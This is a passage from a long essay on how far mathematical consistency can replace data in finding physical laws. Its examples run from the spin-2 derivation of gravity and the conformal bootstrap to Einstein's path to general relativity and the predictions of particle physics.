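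The result is unique only under certain conditions. *Einstein's Equations for Spin 2 Mass 0 from Noether's Converse Hilbertian Assertion* (2016) quotes a list of them from Boulanger and Esole. The theory must obey special relativity, its interactions must be local, and it must have the same number of symmetries and derivatives as the field has without interactions. A derivative measures how quickly the field changes from place to place, so terms with extra derivatives matter little at low energies and a great deal at very high ones. Because the argument restricts the number of derivatives, it fixes gravity only at low energies. It does not determine the coefficients of the extra terms, where differences between theories of quantum gravity would appear.

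Some physicists think even the low-energy derivation proves less than it seems to. *Energy-Momentum of the Gravitational Field* (2008) reports Norbert Straumann's objection that general relativity allows black holes, whose spacetime does not have the simple overall shape of flat space. It also reports Thanu Padmanabhan's view that every such derivation brings in extra assumptions equivalent to treating gravity as geometry. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) accepts that the derivation leads to Einstein's equations, but not that it fully explains why the field should determine which events can cause which. *Unimodular gravity and general relativity from graviton self-interactions* (2014) identifies a close rival, unimodular gravity, that the same reasoning can produce. Its equations differ from Einstein's mainly in how they treat the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space.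 These objections weaken the claim that only one theory is possible, but they still leave very few candidates.

Choosing among the possible spins takes little further data, only about 1.6 bits if three spins are equally likely. A force carried by a spin-1 particle makes like charges repel, whereas masses attract. A spin-0 particle leads to a theory like the one Gunnar Nordström proposed in 1913, in which gravity does not bend light. If Yudkowsky is right that a strong mind could recognise a law from a few clues, it would probably use this kind of reasoning.

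But earlier experiments narrowed the shortlist. Special relativity came from the study of light and electricity, and quantum mechanics from the study of atoms and radiation. Physicists infer that the graviton is massless from gravity's long range. The derivation may not need quantum mechanics, since *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics* (2019) describes Einstein's equations as the simplest local theory, within special relativity, of a massless field that has positive energy and bends light. It does need special relativity, but someone who knew special relativity would have good reason to prefer general relativity to Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance. They would still have to measure the value of G.

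Everyone who developed this route to general relativity also knew the theory already. In 1939, more than twenty years after Einstein published his field equations, Wolfgang Pauli and Markus Fierz noticed that the equation for a massless spin-2 particle was the weak-field form of Einstein's. The derivation shows that a mathematician could have found general relativity this way, but not how hard it would have been to think of trying this approach without knowing the answer.

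### The conformal bootstrap

Consistency can also replace measurements of ordinary matter. If water is heated in a strong closed vessel, the difference between liquid and vapour disappears at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. Near this critical point, the fluid contains denser and thinner patches of every size. The size of the largest patches grows as the temperature T approaches the critical temperature T_c, in proportion to

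|T − T_c|^(−ν)

The exponent ν is about 0.63, so getting ten times closer to the critical temperature makes the largest patches about 4.3 times as wide. Some magnets have the same exponent at the temperature where they lose their magnetism, although their atoms are very different from water molecules. Physicists represent all these systems with the three-dimensional Ising model, a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours.

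In 1970 the Soviet physicist Alexander Polyakov argued that a system at its critical point has conformal symmetry, meaning that its statistical pattern stays the same under any change that preserves angles, even one that magnifies some places more than others. Four years later he proposed calculating the properties of critical points from this symmetry and mathematical consistency alone, an approach physicists now call the conformal bootstrap. In *Conformal bootstrap*, Rychkov (2025) traces its history, including a conference in Kyiv where the Nobel laureate C. N. Yang told Polyakov that he saw no conclusive reason to expect even symmetry under uniform magnification.

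The consistency condition concerns four points in the material. A theorist can calculate how the fluctuations at these points are related by first combining point 1 with point 2 and point 3 with point 4, or by first combining 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Both calculations must give the same answer, so their difference is zero:

Σ λ² F(Δ) = 0

Each term in the sum corresponds to one fluctuating quantity in the material. The quantity's scaling dimension, Δ, measures how fast its correlations fade with distance. Conformal symmetry determines the function F. λ is an unknown real number, so λ² cannot be negative.

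To test a guess about the scaling dimensions, a computer looks for a combination of these equations that makes every term positive. If it finds one, the terms cannot add up to zero and the guess is impossible. This test doesn't require knowing any value of λ. By repeating it for many guesses, theorists can rule out almost all of them, leaving a small island of allowed values.

For the Ising model, physicists add that flipping every arrow changes nothing and that exactly two of the simple quantities have scaling dimensions below 3. These two correspond to the settings an experimenter has to adjust to reach the critical point, such as the temperature and pressure of water. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, found that the two dimensions must be 0.518148806 and 1.41262528, with uncertainties of 24 and 29 in the last two digits. The exponent ν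 is 1/(3 − 1.41262528). Another exponent, η, which describes how correlations fade at the critical point, is 2 × 0.518148806 − 1.

| Method | η | ν |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.01 |
| Approximate theory (renormalisation group) | 0.0362 ± 0.0006 | 0.6292 ± 0.0005 |
| Computer simulation | 0.036284 ± 0.000040 | 0.62998 ± 0.00005 |
| Conformal bootstrap | 0.036297612 ± 0.000000048 | 0.62997097 ± 0.00000012 |

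The first two rows come from Rychkov's summary, and the others from Chang and colleagues. The bootstrap value of ν is about 80,000 times as precise as the experimental one. Given its assumptions, the bootstrap calculation rules out values outside its error range, whereas a simulation only shows that such values are improbable.

This is an unusual case of working out consequences, because nobody had to know the forces between water molecules. Those forces determine the critical temperature and pressure, which the bootstrap cannot calculate. Theorists also have not proved that the Ising island is the only possibility. Rychkov describes a separate, much larger region of allowed values, part of which belongs to theories that have different symmetries but look like the Ising model in the equations used so far. Physicists still know only from experiments and simulations that all the relevant fluids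 and magnets share one set of exponents.

### A disagreement over liquid helium

For helium, the bootstrap result contradicts the best measurement. When cooled to about 2.2 degrees above absolute zero, liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction. Theorists expect this transition to belong to another group, the XY class, in which the arrows can point in any direction in a plane.

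On Earth the weight of the liquid makes the pressure higher at the bottom of a container, so different layers go through the transition at slightly different temperatures. In 1992 Lipa, Nissen and colleagues avoided this by flying the experiment on the Space Shuttle Columbia. Their paper, *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity very near the Lambda Point*, reports measurements of the heat needed to warm the helium at temperatures as close as two billionths of a degree to the transition. They described how this quantity changes near the transition using an exponent, α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003. The standard relation ν = (2 − α)/3 then gives ν = 0.6709 ± 0.0001.

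Simulations gave 0.67169 ± 0.00007, which differs from the experimental value by about eight times the experiment's stated error. *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (Chester, Landry and colleagues, 2019) used the bootstrap to check which was right and obtained 0.67175 ± 0.00010. A more precise simulation in *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling* (Hasenbusch, 2025) implies 0.67172 ± 0.00002. From these figures, α should be about −0.0152.

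The bootstrap and the simulations use such different methods that they are unlikely to share an error. *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023) calls the controversy resolved, and Hasenbusch has little doubt about the theoretical value. He suggests reanalysing the Shuttle data or repeating the experiment. Lipa and colleagues obtained α by fitting a formula to their measurements, so the fit could be wrong even if the measurements are sound.

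However, two calculations about the XY class cannot show that real helium belongs to it. There are good theoretical reasons to think it does, but only a better measurement can test this. *Universal scaling of fluctuations and correlations across the superfluid transition* (2026) reports a new measurement of ν at a superfluid transition, 0.65 ± 0.08. This agrees with the bootstrap value, but its uncertainty is about a hundred times larger than the disagreement over helium.

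### Deriving the scattering formulas of string theory

Some theorists hope that consistency will do for quantum gravity what it did for gravity at low energies. Their main candidate is string theory, in which particles are tiny vibrating strings. In 1968, before anyone had thought of strings, the Italian physicist Gabriele Veneziano wrote down a formula for the amplitude of a collision in which two particles go in and two come out:

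Γ(−s) Γ(−t) / Γ(−s − t)

Here s is the square of the collision energy, t measures how much momentum passes between the particles, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials beyond whole numbers. The formula turned out to describe colliding strings.

In 2024 Clifford Cheung, Grant Remmen and Aaron Hillman tried to derive the string amplitude from a short list of assumptions. They assumed that an infinite sum over intermediate particles reduces to a finite one at certain values of t, which left a family of formulas with three adjustable numbers. *Strings from Almost Nothing* (Cheung, Remmen and colleagues, 2025) removed the remaining freedom with two different assumptions. The first, called ultrasoftness, is that the amplitude can fall faster than any power of the energy at fixed t. The second is that the strength of each intermediate particle's contribution is zero only at the values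 of t where consistency requires it.

Ultrasoftness makes the list of required zeros infinite. Cheung and colleagues then showed that the squared masses of the intermediate particles must be evenly spaced, with the highest spin rising by one at each step, as in string theory. At the second step above the lightest particle, for example, the contribution vanishes only at t = −1 and t = −2. Only Veneziano's formula meets all the conditions. A similar argument gives the corresponding formula for closed strings, which include a graviton. *Bootstrapping Fermionic Veneziano Amplitudes from Regge Zeros* (2026) extends the approach to fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons.

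Cheung and colleagues call the assumption about zeros their least conservative and say that extra zeros would not be inconsistent. An earlier argument that strings are unique also depended on a conjecture about zeros, and that conjecture later turned out to fail quite generally. Ultrasoftness is another large assumption, because ordinary quantum field theories, including the Standard Model, do not have it. The derivation also covers only the simplest approximation to a collision, without the quantum corrections that a full theory would need.

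Other theorists have tried to do without these assumptions and have had to add different ones. *Analytic Bootstrap of the Veneziano Amplitude* (2026) proves that Veneziano's formula is unique, but only by assuming one of two relations already known to hold for strings, which it calls "very limited stringy input". *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap* (2026) finds that minimizing the leading low-energy effect leads to the formula only with an additional assumption about softness at high energies.

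Decades of experiments supported Weinberg's inputs. Nobody has tested ultrasoftness at the energies where quantum gravity matters, and Cheung and colleagues expect no experimental evidence on string theory "in the foreseeable future, or perhaps ever". Their theorem narrows the question of whether string theory is right to whether nature meets a few conditions. This helps physicists find a law, but they would still have to rely on untested assumptions to choose one.

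### What consistency leaves open

The Standard Model passes every known test but still leaves much undecided. Weinberg's argument requires charge to be conserved, but the weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and in theories that do this, quantum effects can violate that conservation. To avoid this violation, called an anomaly, the effects of different particles have to cancel.

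Matter comes in three generations, each a heavier copy of the one before. The lightest contains the up quark, the down quark, the electron and a neutrino. One of the conditions for cancellation is

3(Q_up + Q_down) + Q_neutrino + Q_electron = 0

where Q is electric charge and the 3 is there because each quark comes in three varieties, known as colours. The weak force can turn a down quark into an up quark and an electron into a neutrino, and the charge must change by the same amount in both cases. If the electron's charge is −1 and the neutrino's is 0, the up quark must have a charge of 2/3 and the down quark −1/3. A proton, made of two up quarks and one down quark, then has a charge of exactly +1. Experiments confirm that the proton and electron charges balance to about one part in 10²¹.

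Mathematics here supplies an exact relation that no measurement could have established, but the number of colours, three, came from experiment. With five colours, quark charges of 3/5 and −2/5 would cancel the anomaly equally well. The cancellation works separately within each generation, so it does not explain why there are three generations. Nor does it determine which forces exist. Several larger symmetry groups are also free of the anomaly with suitable particles, as is a world containing only electrons and photons.

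Consistency says even less about the theory's free parameters:

| What physicists have to measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Masses of the six quarks | 6 |
| Masses of the electron and its two heavier relatives | 3 |
| How the weak force mixes the quarks | 4 |
| Strengths of the three forces | 3 |
| Properties of the Higgs field, which gives particles mass | 2 |
| A possible difference between matter and antimatter in the strong force | 1 |
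| **Total in the original theory** | **19** |
| Masses of the three neutrinos | 3 |
| How the weak force mixes the neutrinos and their partners | 4 |
| **Total with neutrino masses** | **26** |

The Standard Model with neutrino masses has two more free parameters if neutrinos are their own antiparticles than if they are not. The heaviest quark has about 340,000 times the mass of the electron, and no accepted principle explains the ratio. If the electron were twice as heavy, atoms would be about half as wide, but the theory would be just as consistent.

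### Eddington and the number 137

Arthur Eddington, an astronomer who had helped organise the 1919 eclipse expeditions, believed that pure reasoning could supply such numbers. He concentrated on the fine-structure constant, a unitless measure of the strength of electromagnetism. In the Standard Model it is a combination of two of the three force strengths.

In 1929 Eddington argued that the inverse of the fine-structure constant must be exactly 136. He got this number by counting the independent entries in a symmetrical table with 16 rows and 16 columns, which is 16 × 17 / 2. The measured value was closer to 137, and he soon found a reason to add one.

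Eddington was an excellent mathematician who had seen the importance of general relativity before most of his colleagues. But a theory of electromagnetism is mathematically consistent whether the inverse of the fine-structure constant is 136 or 140, so there was no contradiction to guide him. His agreement with experiment was also weak evidence. Picking the right whole number between 100 and 200 provides less than seven bits of evidence, and the freedom to choose among a hundred equally natural ways of counting would cancel all of it. Later measurements put the inverse at 137.035999, which is not a whole number. The strength of electromagnetism also changes with energy, and the inverse is about 128 in collisions energetic enough to make a Z boson, one of the carriers of the weak force.

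## How Einstein found general relativity, and what his later method did not find

Eddington failed because neither data nor consistency gave him reason to expect a whole number. General relativity is the usual example of success, since Einstein found a correct law when almost no observation seemed to require a new one. How strongly it supports the case for pure thought depends on what he already knew and what guided him through eight years of work.

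### The evidence Einstein started with

In *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (2020), the historian and philosopher of science John Norton contrasts general relativity with Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Special relativity was already implicit in nineteenth-century experiments on electricity and magnetism, and Einstein worked out how to extract it. He had no comparable set of new results about gravity, but he had several old ones.

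The most important fact was that all bodies fall at the same rate. In Newton's terms, a body's inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals its gravitational mass, which determines how hard gravity pulls on it. According to Zahavy, Newton checked this to one part in a thousand with pendulums, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös later reached one part in a billion. If the ratio of the two masses was equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, Newton's result gives about 9 bits of evidence that it is exactly 1, and Eötvös's gives about 29. Einstein later recalled that he had trusted the rule before he knew of Eötvös's experiments.

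In special relativity, no influence can travel faster than light, but Newton's gravity acts instantly, so one of the two theories had to change. A new theory of gravity had to agree with Newton's law wherever gravity is weak and motion is slow, because two centuries of planetary observations supported that law. It also had to conserve energy and momentum, as every other successful theory did.

Only one observation clearly counted against Newton's theory of gravity, an unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit by about 43 arcseconds a century. At that rate, the unexplained turning takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree.

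### From equal fall to the 1913 theory

In 1907 Einstein tried to rewrite Newton's law of gravity to fit special relativity. In his version, a body's rate of fall depended on its sideways speed, so a hot gas, whose molecules move faster, would fall at a slightly different rate from a cold one. The effect is roughly the square of the speed divided by the square of the speed of light, or about 3 parts in a trillion for air molecules moving at 500 metres per second. That was too small for even Eötvös to detect, but Einstein abandoned the approach anyway because he believed that all bodies fall at exactly the same rate.

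Einstein then started from the fact that gravity accelerates all objects equally. Someone in a closed box accelerating steadily through empty space would see objects dropped together from the same height reach the floor together, just as on Earth. Einstein assumed that no experiment could distinguish being in this box from being at rest on Earth, which is his equivalence principle. Special relativity already described the accelerating box, so he could use it to calculate how gravity affects clocks and light.

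By 1912 he had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields in which the speed of light, c, varies from place to place. Its main equation was

∇²c = kcσ

where σ is the density of matter, k is a constant and ∇²c measures how c at a point differs from its average nearby. This looked like an obvious extension of Newton's theory. Within a month, Einstein noticed that it violated the conservation of momentum. If a rigid, weightless frame held several masses apart, the whole object would start moving by itself. He had to add a term:

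∇²c = k(cσ + (∇c)²/2kc)

The new term is the energy of the gravitational field, so gravity's energy now produced more gravity, as in the much later derivation from a spin-2 particle. After this repair, however, the equivalence principle held only over infinitely small distances. Norton argues that Einstein would weaken this principle, his most famous, when he had to, but never the conservation laws. Einstein chose between these two equations without a new measurement, though physicists had learned the conservation laws from experience.

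Later in 1912 Einstein moved to Zurich, where his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, introduced him to a little-used branch of mathematics for describing curved spaces. Einstein now represented gravity by the metric, a set of ten numbers at each point that determine distances and times. He wanted the equations for the metric to be generally covariant, which means they keep the same form in any system of coordinates. He believed, wrongly, that this would make all motion relative.

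In his notebook from that winter, he sometimes started from the physical requirements and checked the covariance of the result, and sometimes did the reverse. On one page, under Grossmann's name, he wrote down a measure of curvature called the Ricci tensor and marked half of it as the probable basis for a theory of gravity. That half leads to the equations he published on 4 November 1915, but he rejected it in the notebook because he could not reconcile it with both Newton's law and the conservation of energy.

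The fault lay in Einstein's own assumptions. Norton stresses Einstein's belief that space stays flat in a weak, unchanging field. Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn, two other historians of science, put more weight on how Einstein used coordinates. In *Arch and scaffold* (2015), they explain that physicists today choose whatever coordinates suit a problem, whereas Einstein built a single choice into the theory and expected it to meet every physical requirement at once.

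In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a theory with different equations, which met the physical requirements but were not generally covariant. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated that it explained only 18 of the 43 arcseconds a century in the turning of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory left unexplained. Einstein kept the theory because no rival did better.

### November 1915

No new measurement brought the 1913 theory down. In September 1915 Einstein discovered that its equations failed in a rotating system of coordinates, a problem Besso had pointed out two years earlier. In October he found a mistake in his argument that no other equations were possible. On 4 November he returned to the equations from the notebook:

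R_im = −κT_im

T_im describes the energy and momentum of matter, κ is proportional to Newton's constant G, and R_im is the half of the Ricci tensor that he had marked. Three weeks and two corrections later, he had the final version:

G_im = −κ(T_im − ½ g_im T)

Here G_im is the whole Ricci tensor, g_im is the metric and T is a single number calculated from T_im.

On 18 November, between the two corrections, he calculated Mercury's orbit. In each revolution, the long axis turns by an extra angle of

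6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, and the planet goes round about 415 times a century, which gives 43. Astronomers had already measured every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

Einstein could not have learned from Mercury's orbit that his equations still needed one last term. The space around the planet is practically empty, so T_im and T are both zero there and the term vanishes. He added it because it made the energy of matter enter the equations in the same way as the energy of gravity. It also meant he no longer needed a doubtful assumption he had made two weeks earlier, that all matter consists of electromagnetic and gravitational fields.

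From 1912 to 1915, Einstein already had the observations of Mercury and very nearly the right equations, but he did not properly understand the equations. A stronger mathematician might have saved him most of three years, which is good evidence that mathematical power can speed up the discovery of laws.

The German mathematician David Hilbert provides a partial test. He heard Einstein lecture on the 1913 theory in the summer of 1915, and by 20 November he had submitted a paper containing the expression from which the final equations follow. Janssen and Renn point out that in the page proofs Hilbert still accepted Einstein's mistaken argument against general covariance and restricted his equations accordingly. Hilbert was very quick, but he started from a framework that had taken Einstein years to build.

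### Nordström's simpler theory

In 1913 Einstein had a serious rival in the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, whose theory described gravity with one number at each point instead of Einstein's ten and kept the speed of light constant. *An overview of field theories of gravity* (2024) notes that both theories made inertial and gravitational mass equal, conserved energy and momentum, and reduced to special relativity in the absence of gravity. In *Nordström's scalar theory of gravity and the equivalence principle*, Deruelle (2011) writes that Nordström's is the only theory besides general relativity in which even a body's own gravitational energy falls like everything else.

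Einstein admitted that Gunnar Nordström's rival theory was more natural than his own. According to *The Einstein-Nordström Theory* (2012), he wrote to the astronomer Erwin Freundlich in January 1914 that he still had confidence in his own theory. That year he and Adriaan Fokker showed that Nordström's theory could also be written as a law of curvature, R = κT, with one equation instead of the ten in Einstein's theory. Anyone ranking the candidates by simplicity would probably have put Nordström's first.

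The theories gave different predictions for Mercury and for starlight passing the Sun. The last column of the table is based on the figure for Mercury that Einstein quoted in 1915, 45 ± 5 arcseconds, with its errors assumed to follow a bell curve.

| Theory | Extra turn of Mercury's orbit per century | Bending of light at the Sun's edge | Evidence from Mercury for general relativity over this theory |
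|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | 43 arcseconds forwards | 1.75 arcseconds | – |
| Einstein's 1913 theory | 18 arcseconds forwards | 0.83 arcseconds | 21 bits |
| Nordström's theory | 7 arcseconds backwards | none | 78 bits |

The entries for Nordström's theory follow from *Conformal transformations and Nordström's scalar theory of gravity* (2010), which compares it with general relativity using standard measures of how theories of gravity differ. Seventy-eight bits would overcome almost any preference for simplicity, but the figure is too high, because a supporter of Nordström could have kept the theory and blamed the difference on an unseen planet or a cloud of dust near the Sun.

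In Nordström's theory no amount of matter bends light, so observing any bending by matter would rule the theory out. Freundlich travelled to Crimea to photograph the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and Russia interned him. Good photographs would have contradicted both theories, since the true deflection is about twice what Einstein then expected. The 1919 eclipse observations finally ruled out Nordström's theory. Mathematical reasoning had produced two consistent laws and, if anything, had favoured Nordström's, which was wrong.

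### Did mathematics or physics lead to the final equations?

Einstein changed his mind about the value of mathematics in less than two years. In March 1914 he told Besso that the general mathematical theory had only been in his way, but in December 1915 he told him that the mathematically obvious equations had been right all along. Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, interprets this as a real change of method. When physical and mathematical considerations seemed to conflict in 1913, Einstein followed the physics. Two years later, after his old theory had failed, he followed the mathematics and reached the right equations within weeks.

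In *Untying the Knot*, Janssen and Renn (2004) think that Einstein kept to physical reasoning throughout. By 1914 he had built a general framework on the analogy between gravity and electromagnetism, and it let him check that energy was conserved. In his earlier theory, he calculated the gravitational field from a single rate of change of the metric, as one calculates an electric field from a voltage. In 1915 he replaced this with a combination of three such rates. Putting the new definition into the same framework yields the equations of 4 November. Einstein called the old definition "a fateful prejudice" and wrote that the new one had been the key to the solution.

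On this account, he then recognised the equations from his notebook, and the agreement gave him confidence. He presented the mathematical argument because it was shorter, and because a year earlier he had used the physical one to "prove" that the wrong equations were the only possible ones. Part of the disagreement is over how to translate a German phrase in his first November paper. In Norton's translation, Einstein "went back" to the demand for broader covariance, and in Janssen and Renn's, he "was led back" to it.

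Janssen and Renn call their case strong but largely circumstantial. In their 2015 article, they accept that no conclusive evidence shows which step came first, and say that Einstein needed both. Norton also moves somewhat closer to their view in his 2020 paper, where he stresses how tightly the conservation laws and Newton's law limited Einstein's choices, even when Einstein thought he was following the mathematics.

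Even Norton's earlier version only modestly supports the idea that mathematics can replace data. The same mathematics had led Einstein to the same equations in 1912, but he rejected them. In November 1915 he told Hilbert that finding generally covariant equations was easy, and that the hard part was recognising them as a generalisation of Newton's law. He accepted the equations only after comparing them with what physicists had learned from observation.

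### Three decades of unified field theory

Einstein later drew a much bolder lesson, saying in a 1933 lecture at Oxford that "the creative principle resides in mathematics", although experience must still test the result. In his autobiographical notes, he wrote that a theorist who has strong enough formal conditions needs only a little knowledge of facts. He tried to apply this lesson to a unified field theory, which would combine gravity and electromagnetism. *Einstein's Masterpiece*, in The New Atlantis, explains that he also wanted the theory to resolve some of the puzzles of quantum mechanics. He worked on it from the 1920s until his death in 1955 but never succeeded.

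Einstein's later search for a unified field theory is a natural comparison with general relativity, because he worked on both and used more mathematics and less evidence the second time. All bodies fall at the same rate under gravity, which is why gravity can be a property of space and time. Electromagnetism has no counterpart to this, since an electric field accelerates an electron about 1,836 times as much as a proton. Einstein also had no unexplained measurement that a correct theory should reproduce, like the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the rotation of Mercury's orbit.

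Two earlier theories had already shown the danger of relying on mathematical elegance. In 1912 the German physicist Max Abraham proposed a theory of gravity so elegant that, by Einstein's own account, it fooled him for two weeks. Einstein then decided that Abraham had worked formally "without thinking physically". In 1918 the mathematician Hermann Weyl unified gravity and electromagnetism by letting the rate of a clock depend on its past path. Einstein called the theory a stroke of genius but rejected it at once, because atoms act as clocks. If their rates depended on their histories, a gas of hydrogen atoms would not emit light at the sharp, fixed wavelengths that physicists observe. Weyl had first applied his mathematical idea to the wrong problem, but it later became central to theories of the other forces.

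Norton adds that we cannot tell from a single success whether a method is good or was just lucky once. Successful theories may look mathematically simple partly because mathematicians develop new notation to suit them, and because physicists are less likely to find laws that have no simple form. If Janssen and Renn are right, Einstein also misremembered how he had found general relativity, and spent his later years relying on a method that had not really led him to it.

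Other differences weaken the comparison. Einstein was 36 in November 1915 and 76 when he died, and he became increasingly isolated from other physicists. He also ignored much of the evidence that did exist. Experimenters discovered the neutron in 1932, and physicists came to recognise the strong and weak forces, but his unified theories left both forces out. He hoped quantum effects would emerge from his equations and did not build them in. His failure is therefore weak evidence about what an equally mathematical mind could achieve if it used all the available data. Age cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Weyl was 32 when he proposed his theory.

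### Whether the discovery needed a leap

Zahavy's argument that language models cannot invent new premises depends on his view that Einstein reached the equivalence principle through a leap, by imagining how it would feel to fall. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber sees discovery as a form of data compression, a search for the shortest description of what people have observed. Zahavy replies that Newton's theory left almost no errors for a better theory to remove, and that a compressing machine would have explained Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet.

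Einstein's theory does better under compression than this suggests, because a shorter theory scores higher even when the errors stay the same. Describing an unseen planet takes seven numbers, one for its mass and six for its orbit, whereas general relativity gives the 43 arcseconds with no adjustable numbers. A single description of physics that included both special relativity and Newton's instant gravity would also need extra rules to stop them contradicting each other. Nobody has calculated whether these savings would have outweighed the extra length of general relativity's equations in 1915, so Zahavy could still be right about which theory a compressing machine would have selected.

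His argument is stronger when applied to finding laws, because even a good method of scoring theories does not show how to think of the one that would score best. But Einstein began with data showing that different materials fall at the same rate. If they fell at different rates, a person in the closed box could tell gravity from acceleration by dropping two of them, and the equivalence principle would be false. Norton wonders whether equal fall could have led a theorist to curved spacetime even without that principle. Einstein said that no reasonable person would have thought of it, and Norton replies that Einstein could not know that.

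*Eliminative Induction as a Method of Discovery* (Norton, 1995) gives a less mysterious description of the whole process, in which Einstein found his way through a "chaos of possibilities" largely by ruling candidates out. A machine could do much of this elimination, but it would still need a source of candidates, and Einstein's own source was unreliable. Besides the equivalence principle, he believed just as firmly that all of a body's inertia comes from the other matter in the universe, and that general covariance makes all motion relative. The finished theory supported neither of these two ideas.

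## Predictions and surprises in particle physics and cosmology

General relativity and Einstein's later failure are only two cases. Particle physicists and cosmologists have made many more predictions, some from known laws and some from laws they had only guessed. They have also found many things nobody predicted.

### Particles that theorists predicted

In 1928 the British physicist Paul Dirac combined quantum mechanics with special relativity in an equation for the electron. It accounted for the electron's spin and for fine details of the light from hydrogen, but it also had solutions in which the electron had negative energy. Ordinary electrons ought to fall into these states. Dirac suggested that they don't because nearly all the states are full, and that an empty one would look like a particle with a positive charge.

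Dirac first guessed that the particle implied by his equation was the proton, the only positive particle then known. But Hermann Weyl pointed out that the equation requires the particle to have the same mass as an electron, and a proton is far heavier. In 1931 Dirac instead predicted a new particle, the positron. Carl Anderson photographed one the next year among cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space.

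Anderson was not testing Dirac's idea. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler, 2025) reports that Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini were using Dirac's equation to interpret similar evidence at the time, but published later. Chung-Yao Chao had already measured an effect of positrons in 1930, when he found that lead scattered more gamma rays than theory allowed. No one then knew what the result meant, which supports Yudkowsky's view that physicists overlook evidence they already have.

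The table gives masses in GeV, a unit in which a proton's mass is about 0.94.

| Particle | Predicted | Predicted mass | Found | Measured mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positron | 1931 | same as the electron's | 1932 | 0.000511 |
| Omega-minus | 1962 | about 1.68 | 1964 | 1.672 |
| Charm quark | 1970 | about 1.5 | 1974 | about 1.3 |
| W boson | 1967 | about 81 | 1983 | 80.4 |
| Z boson | 1967 | about 92 | 1983 | 91.2 |
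| Higgs boson | 1964 | none | 2012 | 125 |

Most of the predicted masses depended on earlier measurements. Murray Gell-Mann predicted the omega-minus particle from a symmetry that sorts particles into patterns. One pattern has ten places, and experimenters had already found particles for nine of them: four with masses near 1.23 GeV, three near 1.385 and two near 1.53. Each step adds about 0.15 GeV, so the missing particle should have a mass of about 1.68 GeV. The symmetry determined the pattern and its even steps, but the size of the steps came from the nine known particles. Experimenters announced the heaviest two of the nine at the same 1962 conference where Gell-Mann made his prediction.

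The masses of the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak force, follow from two formulas:

m_W = 37.3 GeV / sin θ

m_Z = m_W / cos θ

The figure of 37.3 GeV comes from two measured quantities, the strength of electromagnetism and the lifetime of a particle called the muon. The theory does not predict the angle θ, and nobody had measured it when Weinberg published the theory in 1967, so he could give only minimum masses. Experiments with neutrino beams later showed that sin²θ is about 0.23, which gives 78 GeV for the W and 89 GeV for the Z. Quantum corrections raise both masses by about 4 per cent. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, then converted an accelerator to reach the required energy and found both particles in 1983.

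The prediction of the charm quark also began with a measurement. Certain decays of particles called kaons were far rarer than a theory with three quarks predicted. In 1970 Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani showed that a fourth quark would almost cancel the excess in the predicted rate. The cancellation is imperfect if the quarks have different masses, so in 1974 Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee could estimate the new quark's mass from the small effect that remained. Experimenters found the quark a few months later.

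Theorists predicted every property of the Higgs boson except its mass, which is a free parameter. Without a Higgs boson, the calculated probabilities for collisions between W bosons exceed one above about 1,000 GeV. Physicists therefore knew that the Large Hadron Collider would find either a Higgs boson or something else that made the calculations consistent.

### Predictions that failed

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Glashow proposed the simplest grand unified theory, in which the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces are parts of a single force. In this theory quarks can turn into positrons, so protons eventually decay. Theorists calculated an average lifetime of no more than about 10³¹ years. That is far longer than the age of the universe, but a thousand tonnes of water contain about 3 × 10³² protons, so roughly 30 should decay every year.

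By 1983 an experiment in an Ohio salt mine had seen too few decays for the theory to be right. Super-Kamiokande, a much larger tank of water under a mountain in Japan, has since greatly widened the gap between theory and experiment. Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues, in *Search for Proton Decay via p → e+π0*, reported a minimum lifetime of 1.6 × 10³³ years for decay into a positron and a pion, based on the equivalent of watching 25,500 tonnes of water for a year. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) used nearly 18 times as much data and raised the minimum to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. If the simplest theory were right, about 15,000 protons would have decayed in the water during the observations used in the 2020 paper.

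Physicists have not observed other kinds of proton decay either. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) reports one candidate event for each of two kinds, which is consistent with the number expected from atmospheric neutrinos. The searches have ruled out the simplest grand unified theory but not grand unification itself, because more complicated versions allow longer proton lifetimes.

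Many theorists had higher hopes for supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner whose spin differs by half a unit. Their main reason for expecting these superpartners at the Large Hadron Collider was an argument called naturalness. In quantum theory, other particles affect the mass of the Higgs boson. The top quark has the largest effect, and changes the square of the mass by roughly

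0.04 × Λ²

where Λ is the highest energy at which the Standard Model still holds. If it holds up to 10¹⁹ GeV, where quantum gravity should become important, the change is about 4 × 10³⁶. The square of the observed mass is only about 16,000. Some other number in the theory would have to cancel the change to about 32 digits, which looked like an incredible coincidence.

Superpartners would remove the coincidence because their effects have the opposite sign. The cancellation works well only if they are not much heavier than the Higgs boson, which would put them within the collider's reach, but physicists have found none. In the simplest scenarios, the top quark's partner must be heavier than about 1,300 GeV, which leaves an effect several times as large as the observed value. Supersymmetry could still be true at higher energies, but it would not remove the coincidence as many theorists had hoped.

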